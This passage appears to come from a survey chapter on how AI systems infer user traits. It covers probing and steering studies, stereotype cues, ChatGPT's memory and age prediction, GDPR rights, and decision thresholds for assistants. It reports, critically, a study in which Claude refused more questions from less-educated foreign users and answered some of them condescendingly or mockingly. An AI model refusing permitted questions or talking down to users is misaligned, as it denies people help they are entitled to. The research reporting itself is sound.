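| Education | 33% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes scored within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes scored below the floor. The rise in accuracy through the layers isn't enough to support the original interpretation, because later layers might only put the same clues into a form that a simple probe can use more easily.

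Some of the clues the probes used came from the style of the language model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, their accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Real users write like neither model, so the original accuracies are weak evidence of how well the probes would work on them.

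Garg expresses a probe's advantage as a share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For gender, the rounded figures give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, but the gap is so small that a two-point difference could easily be chance. He contrasts this with probes from another study that distinguish true statements from false ones. Those probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and then scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%, so they recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap. A classifier can't learn anything about Spanish from the wording of number comparisons, so the probes must have used more than wording.

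These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, because the word-counting baseline was so accurate that the probes had almost no room to beat it. A better test would use clues that a language model could interpret but a word counter couldn't learn from its training examples. For example, a user might mention watching the first Moon landing on television. If no training conversation mentioned the landing, a word counter couldn't use that clue to estimate her age, but a language model that estimated users' ages could work out that she was over 60.

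### What steering still shows

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model's answers by changing its activations, a technique called steering. They took a probe's weights as a direction and pushed the activations along it:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

They set the strength N at 8 and applied the push in ten of the model's layers until the reply was complete. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered once towards each of two contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two groups. Guessing would give the correct match about half the time.

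| Attribute | Correct matches with control probes | Correct matches with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

Garg's reanalysis does not undermine these results, because it did not test the effect of changing the activations. The results show that Llama-2-Chat contains directions that can alter its answers in ways that fit a group. They also show that a probe that reads an attribute more accurately does not necessarily steer the model better, since the reading probes were more accurate than the control probes but worse at steering for all four attributes.

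Steering doesn't show that the model's activations shift along these directions in an ordinary conversation, or shift far enough to affect what it writes. The directions may also represent something other than a fact about the user. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the model suggested direct and connecting flights without steering, but after they steered it towards low socioeconomic status, its answer stated that there were no direct flights. Steering may have made the model represent the user as poor, or it may have made the model more likely to write about cheap travel.

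### People using the dashboard

The researchers built the probes into a chatbot with a panel that showed its current estimates of the user and let the user change them. Nineteen people asked it for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education matched the participants' own answers 78% of the time on average.

This is weak evidence that the estimates distinguished between participants, because the participants were so similar. All of them had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women. A program that described everyone as an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time. The chatbot was less accurate than that, though it had no information about who had signed up. Averaged over all turns, its estimates were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

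The participants' experiences give more evidence on whether answers depend on the estimates. The chatbot was recommending dresses to one man who had not mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that its estimate was female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which an estimate was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and then moved the estimate of his socioeconomic status towards low, and the new itinerary lasted eight days.

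Three participants thought the replies were more detailed when they set their gender to male. Another, a woman who also got better answers with that setting, said she was sad that the settings for a better answer did not match her profile. Participants knew which setting they had chosen, so expectation may account for some of these impressions, but not for the two missing days. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the estimates, but on average participants rated their wish to see them at 6.1 out of 7.

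### Stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that the users in the dashboard study's invented conversations mostly revealed their characteristics through stereotypes. To separate stereotypes from explicit statements, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. Some simulated users began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others gave only a greeting. Both groups then spent six rounds asking about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In one template, the user names a favourite food, which might be bread, which the researchers treated as neutral, or miso soup, which they treated as a stereotype of Asian users.

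The probes were trained only on the opening introductions, with a "no information" option for greetings that revealed nothing, so their training data didn't mention the soup or the bread. If a probe trained on statements such as "I am Asian" responds to miso soup, shared wording can't be the reason. This makes the test stronger than the one in the dashboard study.

The effect was large in some cases. By the end of conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. OLMo 2 7B responded less to many of the stereotypes.

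The models' direct answers rarely showed this. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the stereotyped group appeared in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot directly what it has inferred about a user may therefore tell the user little.

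Stereotypes could also outweigh what users had said about themselves. When a conversation contained a stereotype that conflicted with the user's stated gender, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Steering the model towards the stated group largely corrected this. But when users had not stated their group, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect requests. Developers therefore can't assume that steering towards a probe's "no information" direction will stop a model from using an inference.

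The probe readings may not always reflect what a model infers about the user. During neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although a topic such as bread doesn't suggest that a user is under 11. A mention of miso soup might also activate a model's representation of Asia without the model connecting Asia to the user. Researchers could test this by having users ask about the soup on behalf of a friend. If the model represents the user rather than the topic, the probe should respond less to the friend's tastes than to the user's own.

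### Topics in real conversations

Templates show that a model can respond to a stereotype, but not how often that matters for real users. The 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues used 34,532 conversations between people and chatbots from two existing collections, whose participants had reported their characteristics. In one collection, participants from 75 countries chose what to say, although the organisers asked many to discuss something controversial or related to their values.

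The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the ones they probed, to infer seven characteristics from single conversations in that collection. The scores below are equivalent to the percentage of correct answers.

| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the most common group | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
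| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi did better than random guessing on everything except education, but it did better than always guessing the most common group only on gender and English proficiency. Its step-by-step reasoning was switched off to save computing time, and it might do better with reasoning on.

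Probes trained on some of the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B beat both baselines for nearly every characteristic, so the activations did contain some information about users. The best scores were only about 40 out of 100 when all the groups were possible answers, and about 70 when there were only two, equally common groups. The dashboard study's probes scored above 90 on conversations that a language model had written to reveal the characteristic being predicted.

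To see whether advice differed between groups, the researchers added questions about salaries, medical care, law, government benefits and politics to the end of each conversation, 50 on each subject. Many of the differences were statistically significant but small. When the salaries that models recommended differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, no two groups received different answers to more than two questions in 50.

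Recommended salaries differed far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000. The topic was usually the best predictor of these differences. Llama recommended higher salaries to people who had been discussing luxury travel and lower ones to people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search. This table shows the average gap between Gemma's salary recommendations for pairs of users.

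| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic made a difference of $173 to $194, while changing the group made a difference of $4 to $25.

Topics can nevertheless produce unequal advice, because groups talk about different things. Younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. This can happen without the model estimating anyone's age. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models more often told people who had discussed pets to see a doctor. Including topics in the analysis reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 15%, so topics accounted for only part of the group differences.

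The user with the stained dress might therefore receive a lower salary suggestion because she mentioned a wedding. A man who asked about the same stain would receive the same suggestion, though fewer men might ask. Correcting the model's estimate of the user's gender would not help either of them. Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, but this worked only for the political questions.

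The added questions were unrelated to the conversations before them, whereas a person who asks about pay after discussing her own career may give the model more relevant clues. The participants were also paid to chat, so they may have confided less than people do in private.

### Less accurate answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models answered factual questions less accurately for some people. Each of its 1,817 multiple-choice questions followed a short biography of the user. Of these questions, 1,000 covered science and the rest targeted common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. They stated or strongly signalled these traits, so the experiment tested whether answers depended on them, not whether models could infer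 them from subtle clues.

On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with little education or weak English than when given no biography. A further experiment changed only the user's education and country, keeping hobbies and other details the same. These are the percentages of science questions each model answered correctly.

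| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| United States, high education | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iran, high education | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| United States, low education | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, low education | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Only Claude fits the pattern of worse answers for less educated users from both countries. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and it was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from simply having a biography in the prompt.

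Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. The other two models refused these users slightly less often than they did without a biography. In one case, Claude answered a question about which bombs release most of their energy as heat when it had no biography, but told a man from a Russian village that it would rather discuss fishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

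In some of these replies, Claude may have been playing the person in the biography instead of judging what that person could understand. When asked about eggs, for example, it replied in the dialect of a rural American and said it had never heard of such things. Several of the biographies were written in exaggerated dialect or broken English, which could have prompted this role-play, and the researchers acknowledge that such caricatures may have inflated the results. A cleaner test would use questions that real people wrote themselves.

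The 2026 study of topics comes closer to that with newer models, though it isn't a replication. With Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.6, education and English proficiency were among the characteristics for which advice differed least. But the study measured whether the advice differed, not whether it was correct, and its participants didn't state their education before asking a question. A model could treat all these participants alike and still give worse answers to someone who did state their education. Developers can also train a model to treat vulnerable users differently (see "Exploiting and changing the people who are modelled").

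It isn't clear how far results from stated profiles carry over to ordinary conversation. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models the same facts about a user either as a profile or through a simulated conversation about careers, then asked the models questions from a survey of values. In both formats, most models changed their answers with the user's age and education, and those better at reasoning were more consistent between the two. However, human judges found that the simulated users explicitly mentioned between three and four of their five characteristics on average, so the models often didn't need to infer them.

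### What ChatGPT stores about its users

A chatbot with a memory can combine clues from hundreds of conversations, each of which may reveal little on its own. ChatGPT's memory feature writes short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. Unlike activations, these notes are in plain language, so researchers can read them without a probe.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries about 65 of them, drawn from 1,058 conversations. Users requested only 84 of these entries (4.1%), and ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95.4%, in 7,051 memory updates. It contrasts this with OpenAI's help page, which told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users can delete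 entries or switch the feature off, but they seldom decide what ChatGPT saves.

When ChatGPT creates an entry without a request, it may be recording what the user said or inferring something more. If a user mentions that she is a vegetarian while asking for a recipe, the system can record that statement without inferring anything. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study of 80 people, describes an inference. One participant asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the participant liked Nirvana. That is a sensible guess, but people also ask such questions when they are buying a present for someone else.

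InternetUA reports that 52% of the entries contained psychological details about the user and 28% contained personal data under European law. Neither figure measures how many entries were inferred or wrong. OpenAI introduced a new memory system in January 2026, after the researchers collected their data, so the mix of entries may have changed.

Memory entries make it easier to test whether answers depend on a stored fact. A researcher can ask the same question before and after deleting an entry, enough times to account for the normal variation between replies. But the deleted fact may still affect answers if the system can draw on the old conversations.

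### Rights over inferences under the GDPR

The 80 participants obtained their histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 15(3) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them. The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the information doesn't have to be true or come from that person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same definition in an earlier law covered opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers.

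A note in someone's account that she likes Nirvana is therefore personal data, whether she said so or ChatGPT inferred it. Nearly every memory entry about an identifiable user would qualify under this definition, so the 28% figure must refer to a narrower category.

| Right | What the user could do about the note | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Obtain a copy and learn what the company uses it for | The company can protect other people's rights and its trade secrets |
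| Correction | Have it corrected, or add that she was asking for her nephew | She may struggle to show that a judgement of her personality is inaccurate |
| Deletion | Have it erased, for example if the company no longer needs it | The company can refuse on certain grounds, such as a legal duty to keep it |
| Objection | Object if the company relies on its own "legitimate interests" | The company can continue if it has compelling reasons, except in direct marketing |
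| Portability | Take her own messages to another service | The right covers data she provided, and regulators' guidance excludes inferences |
| Automated decisions | Challenge a decision that a computer made alone | The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, which most chatbot replies don't |

The law has stricter rules for sensitive data, including information about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent or another specific justification to process it. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. A note that a user takes insulin can therefore be sensitive even if it never mentions diabetes.

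These rights work best for inferences that a company records. A model computes new activations for each reply, and the service normally discards them afterwards. If Llama-2-Chat represented the man in the dashboard study as a woman when it recommended dresses, a copy of his data would include the recommendation but not the inferred gender, so he would have no statement to correct.

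## When an estimate is certain enough to act on

Suppose an email program estimates a 70% probability that its user wants to add a meeting to her calendar. That is probably high enough for the program to open the calendar, since she can close it in seconds if the guess is wrong. It isn't high enough for the program to accept the invitation for her, because she might then have to cancel on a client.

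Horvitz turned this idea into a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which covers interfaces where either the user or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a research program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the details for her to check.

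### The threshold for acting

The rule compares four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz scores each outcome from 0 to 1. These invented figures use seconds of the user's time instead, because they are easier to follow.

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The program opens it | Saves her 20 seconds | Costs her 10 seconds |
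| The program does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, opening it saves her 20p − 10(1 − p) seconds on average. This is positive when p is above one third, so the program should open the calendar only then.

The same steps give a general formula. Acting and not acting are equally good when:

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted) = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

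Here u is the value of an outcome to the user. Let M be the cost of failing to act when she wants the action, which is u(act, wanted) − u(don't act, wanted). Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, which is u(don't act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The equation then becomes p × M = (1 − p) × W, and solving it for p gives the threshold:

p\* = W / (W + M)

The threshold for acting depends only on how harmful a wrong action is relative to a missed one. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and if a wrong action is four times as harmful as a missed one, it is 80%.

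The harm done by a mistake depends on the situation, so the threshold should too. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If it wasted 60 seconds of her time instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 33% to 75%. The threshold should fall on a large screen, where the calendar is less likely to cover what she is reading, and when she is in a hurry, because having to open the calendar herself is then a greater inconvenience.

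The rule works only if p is the probability that the user wants the action, which may be much lower than the probability that the program has guessed her goal correctly. The Office Assistant's letter message went wrong because many people who were writing letters didn't want help.

The probability also has to be well calibrated. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that were relevant to scheduling and 500 that were not. If only a tenth of a user's messages concern scheduling, a program trained on equal numbers will overestimate the probability unless it corrects for the difference. When it estimated 60%, the true probability would be about 14%, well below the threshold. LookOut could reduce this error by continuing to learn from the user's own messages. Gumbo, the assistant built on General User Models, by contrast gave many true statements too little confidence, so a program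 that acted only on scores above a threshold would often fail to help.

### Asking the user first

A question usually wastes less of the user's time than an unwanted action, but it also delays an action she does want. Suppose that she takes 4 seconds to answer a question and always answers correctly. Asking then saves her 20p − 4 seconds on average. This is better than doing nothing if p is above 20%, and better than opening the calendar straight away if p is below 60%. The single threshold of 33% is now two thresholds, and the program should ask when p is between them.

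In general, if a question takes Q of the user's time whether or not they want the action, the program should ask when p is between Q / M and 1 − Q / W. The table applies this rule to three situations in which a correct action saves the user 20 seconds.

| Action | Cost if unwanted | Cost of a question | Threshold without asking | Range for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 10 seconds | 4 seconds | 33% | 20% to 60% |
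| Open it while she is concentrating | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Accept the meeting for her | 20 minutes | 4 seconds | 98.4% | 20% to 99.7% |

When a mistake would be serious, the program should be nearly certain before acting without permission, but it doesn't need to be more certain before asking. A question disrupts the user more when she is concentrating, so the range of probabilities in which the program should ask is narrower. In the first situation, if a question about opening the calendar delayed her by more than about 7 seconds, the program should never ask.

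LookOut could also respond to uncertainty by doing less. If it couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the user to choose the day. If she didn't answer a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The program waited longer for an answer when it calculated that she was more likely to want help. It also waited before offering help so that she could read the message first, because several users in a study had preferred to spend longer on longer messages before accepting help. Users could set the thresholds for acting or specify how bad each kind of mistake would be.

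### Which question to ask

An assistant that can ask many questions has to choose among them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best result it can expect without asking.

In the calendar example, suppose p is 50%. If the program doesn't ask, its best choice is to open the calendar, which saves 5 seconds on average. If it knew the answer, it would save 20 seconds half the time and waste nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. The question is therefore worth 5 seconds, slightly more than the 4 it takes to answer. At 90%, the question is worth only 1 second, because the answer would seldom change what the program does.

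The researchers' example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. Knowing the type of wood would be more valuable if the picture were for a furniture catalogue.

Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about images. They took very detailed image descriptions, split each into separate details and hid some of them. Another model turned the remaining details into a short request. Qwen3-8B could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked, and who might run out of patience. It then wrote its own description of the image and was rewarded only for the share of the hidden details it included.

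The researchers tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions, in which each person tried to produce an image that matched a reference picture. With the trained assistant, the images matched significantly better, and people answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. Participants could look up the answers in the reference picture, but someone with only a vague idea of the picture she wants may have no answer about the table, or may invent one because the assistant asked.

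A test that rewards chatbots for asking questions may not penalise unnecessary ones. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether chatbots ask for clarification, and deducts 4 points out of 10 if a model's questions miss the most important unknown. But every request in the test lacks crucial information, so a chatbot that questioned users about everything could score well and still be exhausting to use.

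### Looking beyond the next action

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, call Horvitz's method myopic because it counts only the immediate benefits and drawbacks of each action. They model the user and the assistant as two agents who take turns working on a shared task, where neither can fully observe what the other knows or wants. This kind of model is called a partially observable stochastic game. The assistant looks for the way of acting that gives the best total result over the whole interaction.

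The threshold rule can rule out a question worth asking when the answer would be useful more than once. Suppose there is a 15% probability that a user wants her calendar when she opens a message from a new colleague. Asking would save her 3 seconds on average and take 4, so a system following the rule would never ask. But if she would give the same answer for the colleague's next ten messages, one 4-second question would save her 30 seconds on average.

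The two-agent model also allows for users who adapt to the assistant. A user may close the calendar as soon as it opens to teach the program to stop opening it. A program that considered only the present message would infer only that she didn't want the calendar this time.

The model is much harder to use than the threshold rule. Gori and colleagues say that computing a general solution is infeasible, so designers have to simplify the model, for example by assuming that they know how the user will behave. They add that both methods need good information about users, such as how much an interruption bothers them. The threshold rule may be enough for a calendar that the user can close at once. It leaves out more when a decision lasts for months and people have a reason to change their behaviour to influence that decision.

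### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI makes such a decision when it estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. On 20 January 2026, it announced that it was introducing age prediction on its consumer plans, with the European Union to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how her use changes over time and her stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics she talks about.

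The system can use its estimate of a user's age instead of the date of birth she gave when she registered. Overriding an explicit instruction raises further questions (see "Whether to defer to a user who may be mistaken").

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot with more restrictions and more help with studying. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are automatically placed in it if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* that OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

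The teen version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It can also steer a user who wants a quick homework answer towards working it out. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can still use ChatGPT for most purposes, but she might be unable to act out a violent scene for a novel she is writing.

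When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to what it calls the "safer experience". In Horvitz's terms, this is a low threshold for restricting an account. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in its announcements, but any threshold implies a view about how much harm each kind of error does. If the company restricted every account with at least a 20% probability of belonging to a minor, it would be treating a missed minor as four times as harmful as a wrongly restricted adult.

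The harm done by a wrong estimate also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic text conversations, but postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Such a mode would make it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would restrict more adults throughout ChatGPT, including those with no interest in erotica. OpenAI could avoid this by setting a lower threshold for erotic conversations than for the rest of the service.

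### How many accounts the system gets wrong

The best-known figure for the system's accuracy comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that it had at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so an error rate like that could affect millions of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

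That figure covers only one of the two possible errors. OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect", but neither it nor the January and August announcements give the share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors. The table below uses an assumed rate of 5%, and an assumed 100 minors per 1,000 accounts, which roughly fits 100 million teenagers among a billion weekly users.

| | Classed as a minor | Classed as an adult | Total |
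|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

The system would class 133 accounts as belonging to minors, but 45 of these (34%) would belong to adults. The share is this high because adults outnumber minors nine to one, even though the system is wrong about only one adult in 20. The detector for rare emergencies in "Estimating emotional states and traits" produces mostly false alarms for the same reason.

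The real share of adults among restricted accounts could be higher, because the table includes teenagers who gave their true age, and OpenAI doesn't need a prediction to place them in the teen version. Suppose 80 of the 100 minors gave their true age. The system would then have to find the other 20 among 920 accounts registered as adults. If it still missed 12% of these minors, it would correctly identify about 18 and wrongly restrict the same 45 adults, so adults would make up 72% of the accounts it restricted.

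It is also unclear which minors the 12% refers to. If it covered all 100 minors, and the system correctly classed the 80 who had given their true age, all 12 errors would fall among the other 20, and the system would miss 60% of the teenagers it was designed to find. Neither Engadget nor The Decoder describes how OpenAI measured the figure. When the teen version launched, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reported that outsiders didn't know how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who had given a false age.

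The organisation later tested this with accounts registered to adults. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts suggesting that the user was a teenager (The Indian Express, *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*). The prompts mentioned middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission, and some stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated ages in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

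An explicit statement of age should be strong evidence, even though adults sometimes write fiction or ask questions on a child's behalf. Suppose 5% of the accounts registered to adults belong to minors. If one in ten of those minors says she is 13 in a given week, and only one in a thousand adults does, the statement raises the probability that the account belongs to a minor from 5% to 84%. A system that used such statements would restrict the account unless its threshold was very high. OpenAI says it considers general topics and patterns over time, which might explain why a week of explicit statements had no effect.

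The test shows that the system can miss obvious cases, but not how often it does. The 982 prompts came from far fewer accounts, and each account counts as only one success or failure. The testers also didn't behave like ordinary teenagers, whose hours and habits might have revealed more over several months. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the test, so the institute's criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the company.

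### Protecting minors and restricting adults

The main argument for age prediction is that the alternatives are worse. If OpenAI relied on stated ages, any teenager could get the adult version by entering a false date of birth. If it checked everyone, all 900 adults in the example would have to show their faces or documents to use the full service. With prediction, only the 45 adults whom the system mistook for minors would have to do this, and the system would place 88 of the 100 minors in the teen version.

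Those 45 adults are restricted through no fault of their own, and to remove the restriction they have to give a company more personal information than they gave when they registered. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one user who called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies" and another who would rather cancel their subscription than send one. Such complaints show that the system misclassifies some adults, but not how many.

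Prediction also affects people it classifies correctly. OpenAI analyses the habits of all 1,000 users to avoid asking 900 adults for documents. A user can stop this analysis by verifying her age, if her account offers that option, but she then has to send a selfie or document to a third party. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* distinguishes age inference, which relies on behaviour, from age verification, and notes that OpenAI's system depends on both because users have to appeal against an inference through biometric verification.

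OpenAI can't replace the selfie with a simple question. In the calendar example, the user had no reason to lie, so the system could rely on her answer. But a teenager who entered a false date of birth would also say she was over 18 if ChatGPT asked. If every user gives the same answer, the answer can't change the estimate. A useful check has to be harder for a minor to pass than for an adult, which also makes it more of a burden for adults than a question.

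When its estimate was uncertain, LookOut asked the user before acting. ChatGPT instead moves the account to the teen version first, then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify her age. Anyone who ignores the message stays on the teen version, which protects minors but also restricts misclassified adults. This order makes sense if missing a minor is the more serious error and adults can easily correct their own cases.

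### Contesting a wrong estimate

A user has to know about an estimate before she can contest it. ChatGPT's account settings show whether the system treats her as under 18 or as an adult. She can't edit her date of birth there, but she can verify her age at any time if an updated prediction has moved her from the adult version to the teen version.

Persona, an outside company, carries out the check. It asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. When it checks a document, it compares the photograph with the selfie and reads the date of birth. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

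This procedure has gaps. An adult who looks young could fail a selfie check after the first system has misjudged her, because the check is also an estimate. Verification isn't available for every account, and the help page warns that the mobile app sometimes shows the option to people who can't use it. Users can write to OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction, but the help page describes no way to find out which signals counted against an account. For example, a nurse who uses ChatGPT after her night shifts can prove her age but can't correct what the system inferred from her hours.

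Other systems make correction much easier. Users of Tempo, which infers people's life goals, can reword or delete a goal without proving anything, because a false correction would harm nobody else. For the same reason, the man in the dashboard study whom the chatbot took for a woman could change that estimate himself. A system has better grounds to require evidence when users have a motive to lie and a false correction could cause serious harm. Even then, it could ask only for what it needs. Before giving someone access to the adult version of ChatGPT, a company needs to know that she is over 18, not her exact date of birth.

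An easy appeal also lets OpenAI justify restricting accounts at a lower probability, because a mistaken restriction does little harm to an adult who can remove it in a minute. The harm is much greater if she has no camera or suitable document, or has good reason to fear a data leak. LookOut's users could reject a wrong guess just by saying "go away".

Appeals mostly reveal one kind of error, because adults placed in the teen version have a reason to complain and teenagers placed in the adult version usually don't. If OpenAI adjusted its system mainly in response to complaints, it would restrict fewer adults and miss more minors. Successful appeals could still give a minimum for the share of restrictions that were wrong. If 20 of the 133 restricted users in the example proved that they were adults, that share would be at least 15%. To estimate how many minors the system misses, someone would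 need to test it on accounts whose users' ages they knew. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* reports that Common Sense Media has called for independent evaluations of OpenAI's age detection.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

In the table for 1,000 accounts, the system is 94.3% accurate. A program that classed everyone as an adult would be 90% accurate but would protect no minors. The two figures are similar because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed minor and a wrongly restricted adult. To choose between the programs, OpenAI has to decide how serious each error is, which it can't learn from more accurate measurements.

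An average error rate also doesn't show whether some groups are misjudged more often than others. TechRadar suggests that the system is more likely to misjudge people who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects that interest teenagers. This is a guess based on the signals OpenAI lists, but it is plausible. Suppose that 90 of the 900 adults teach teenagers or work at night, and that the system wrongly restricts 30% of them but only 2.2% of the others. It would restrict 27 people in the first group and 18 in the second, for a total of 45 adults and an average error rate of 5%. Someone in the first group, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on puberty, would be about 14 times as likely to be restricted as an adult in the second.

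The same errors could be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another. Restricting 45 adults might be reasonable if they lose only violent role-play and can restore it in a minute. The errors would be much harder to defend if the system closed their accounts, reported them to an employer or gave them no way to appeal.

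## Whether to defer to a user who may be mistaken

A calendar assistant notices that two of a user's meetings overlap and proposes moving her call with a client in Tokyo to the next day. She refuses. She may have information that the assistant lacks, for example that the client will be travelling that day. Or she may have mixed up the time zones and not realised that the meetings clash. If the assistant overrules her in the first case, she may lose the client, and if it obeys her in the second, she will miss a meeting.

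The threshold rule for acting (see "When an estimate is certain enough to act on") helps a system decide whether to ask the user a question, but it treats the answer as correct. To decide what to do with an answer that may be wrong, the system also needs to estimate how well the user judges the subject of the question.

### Assistance games

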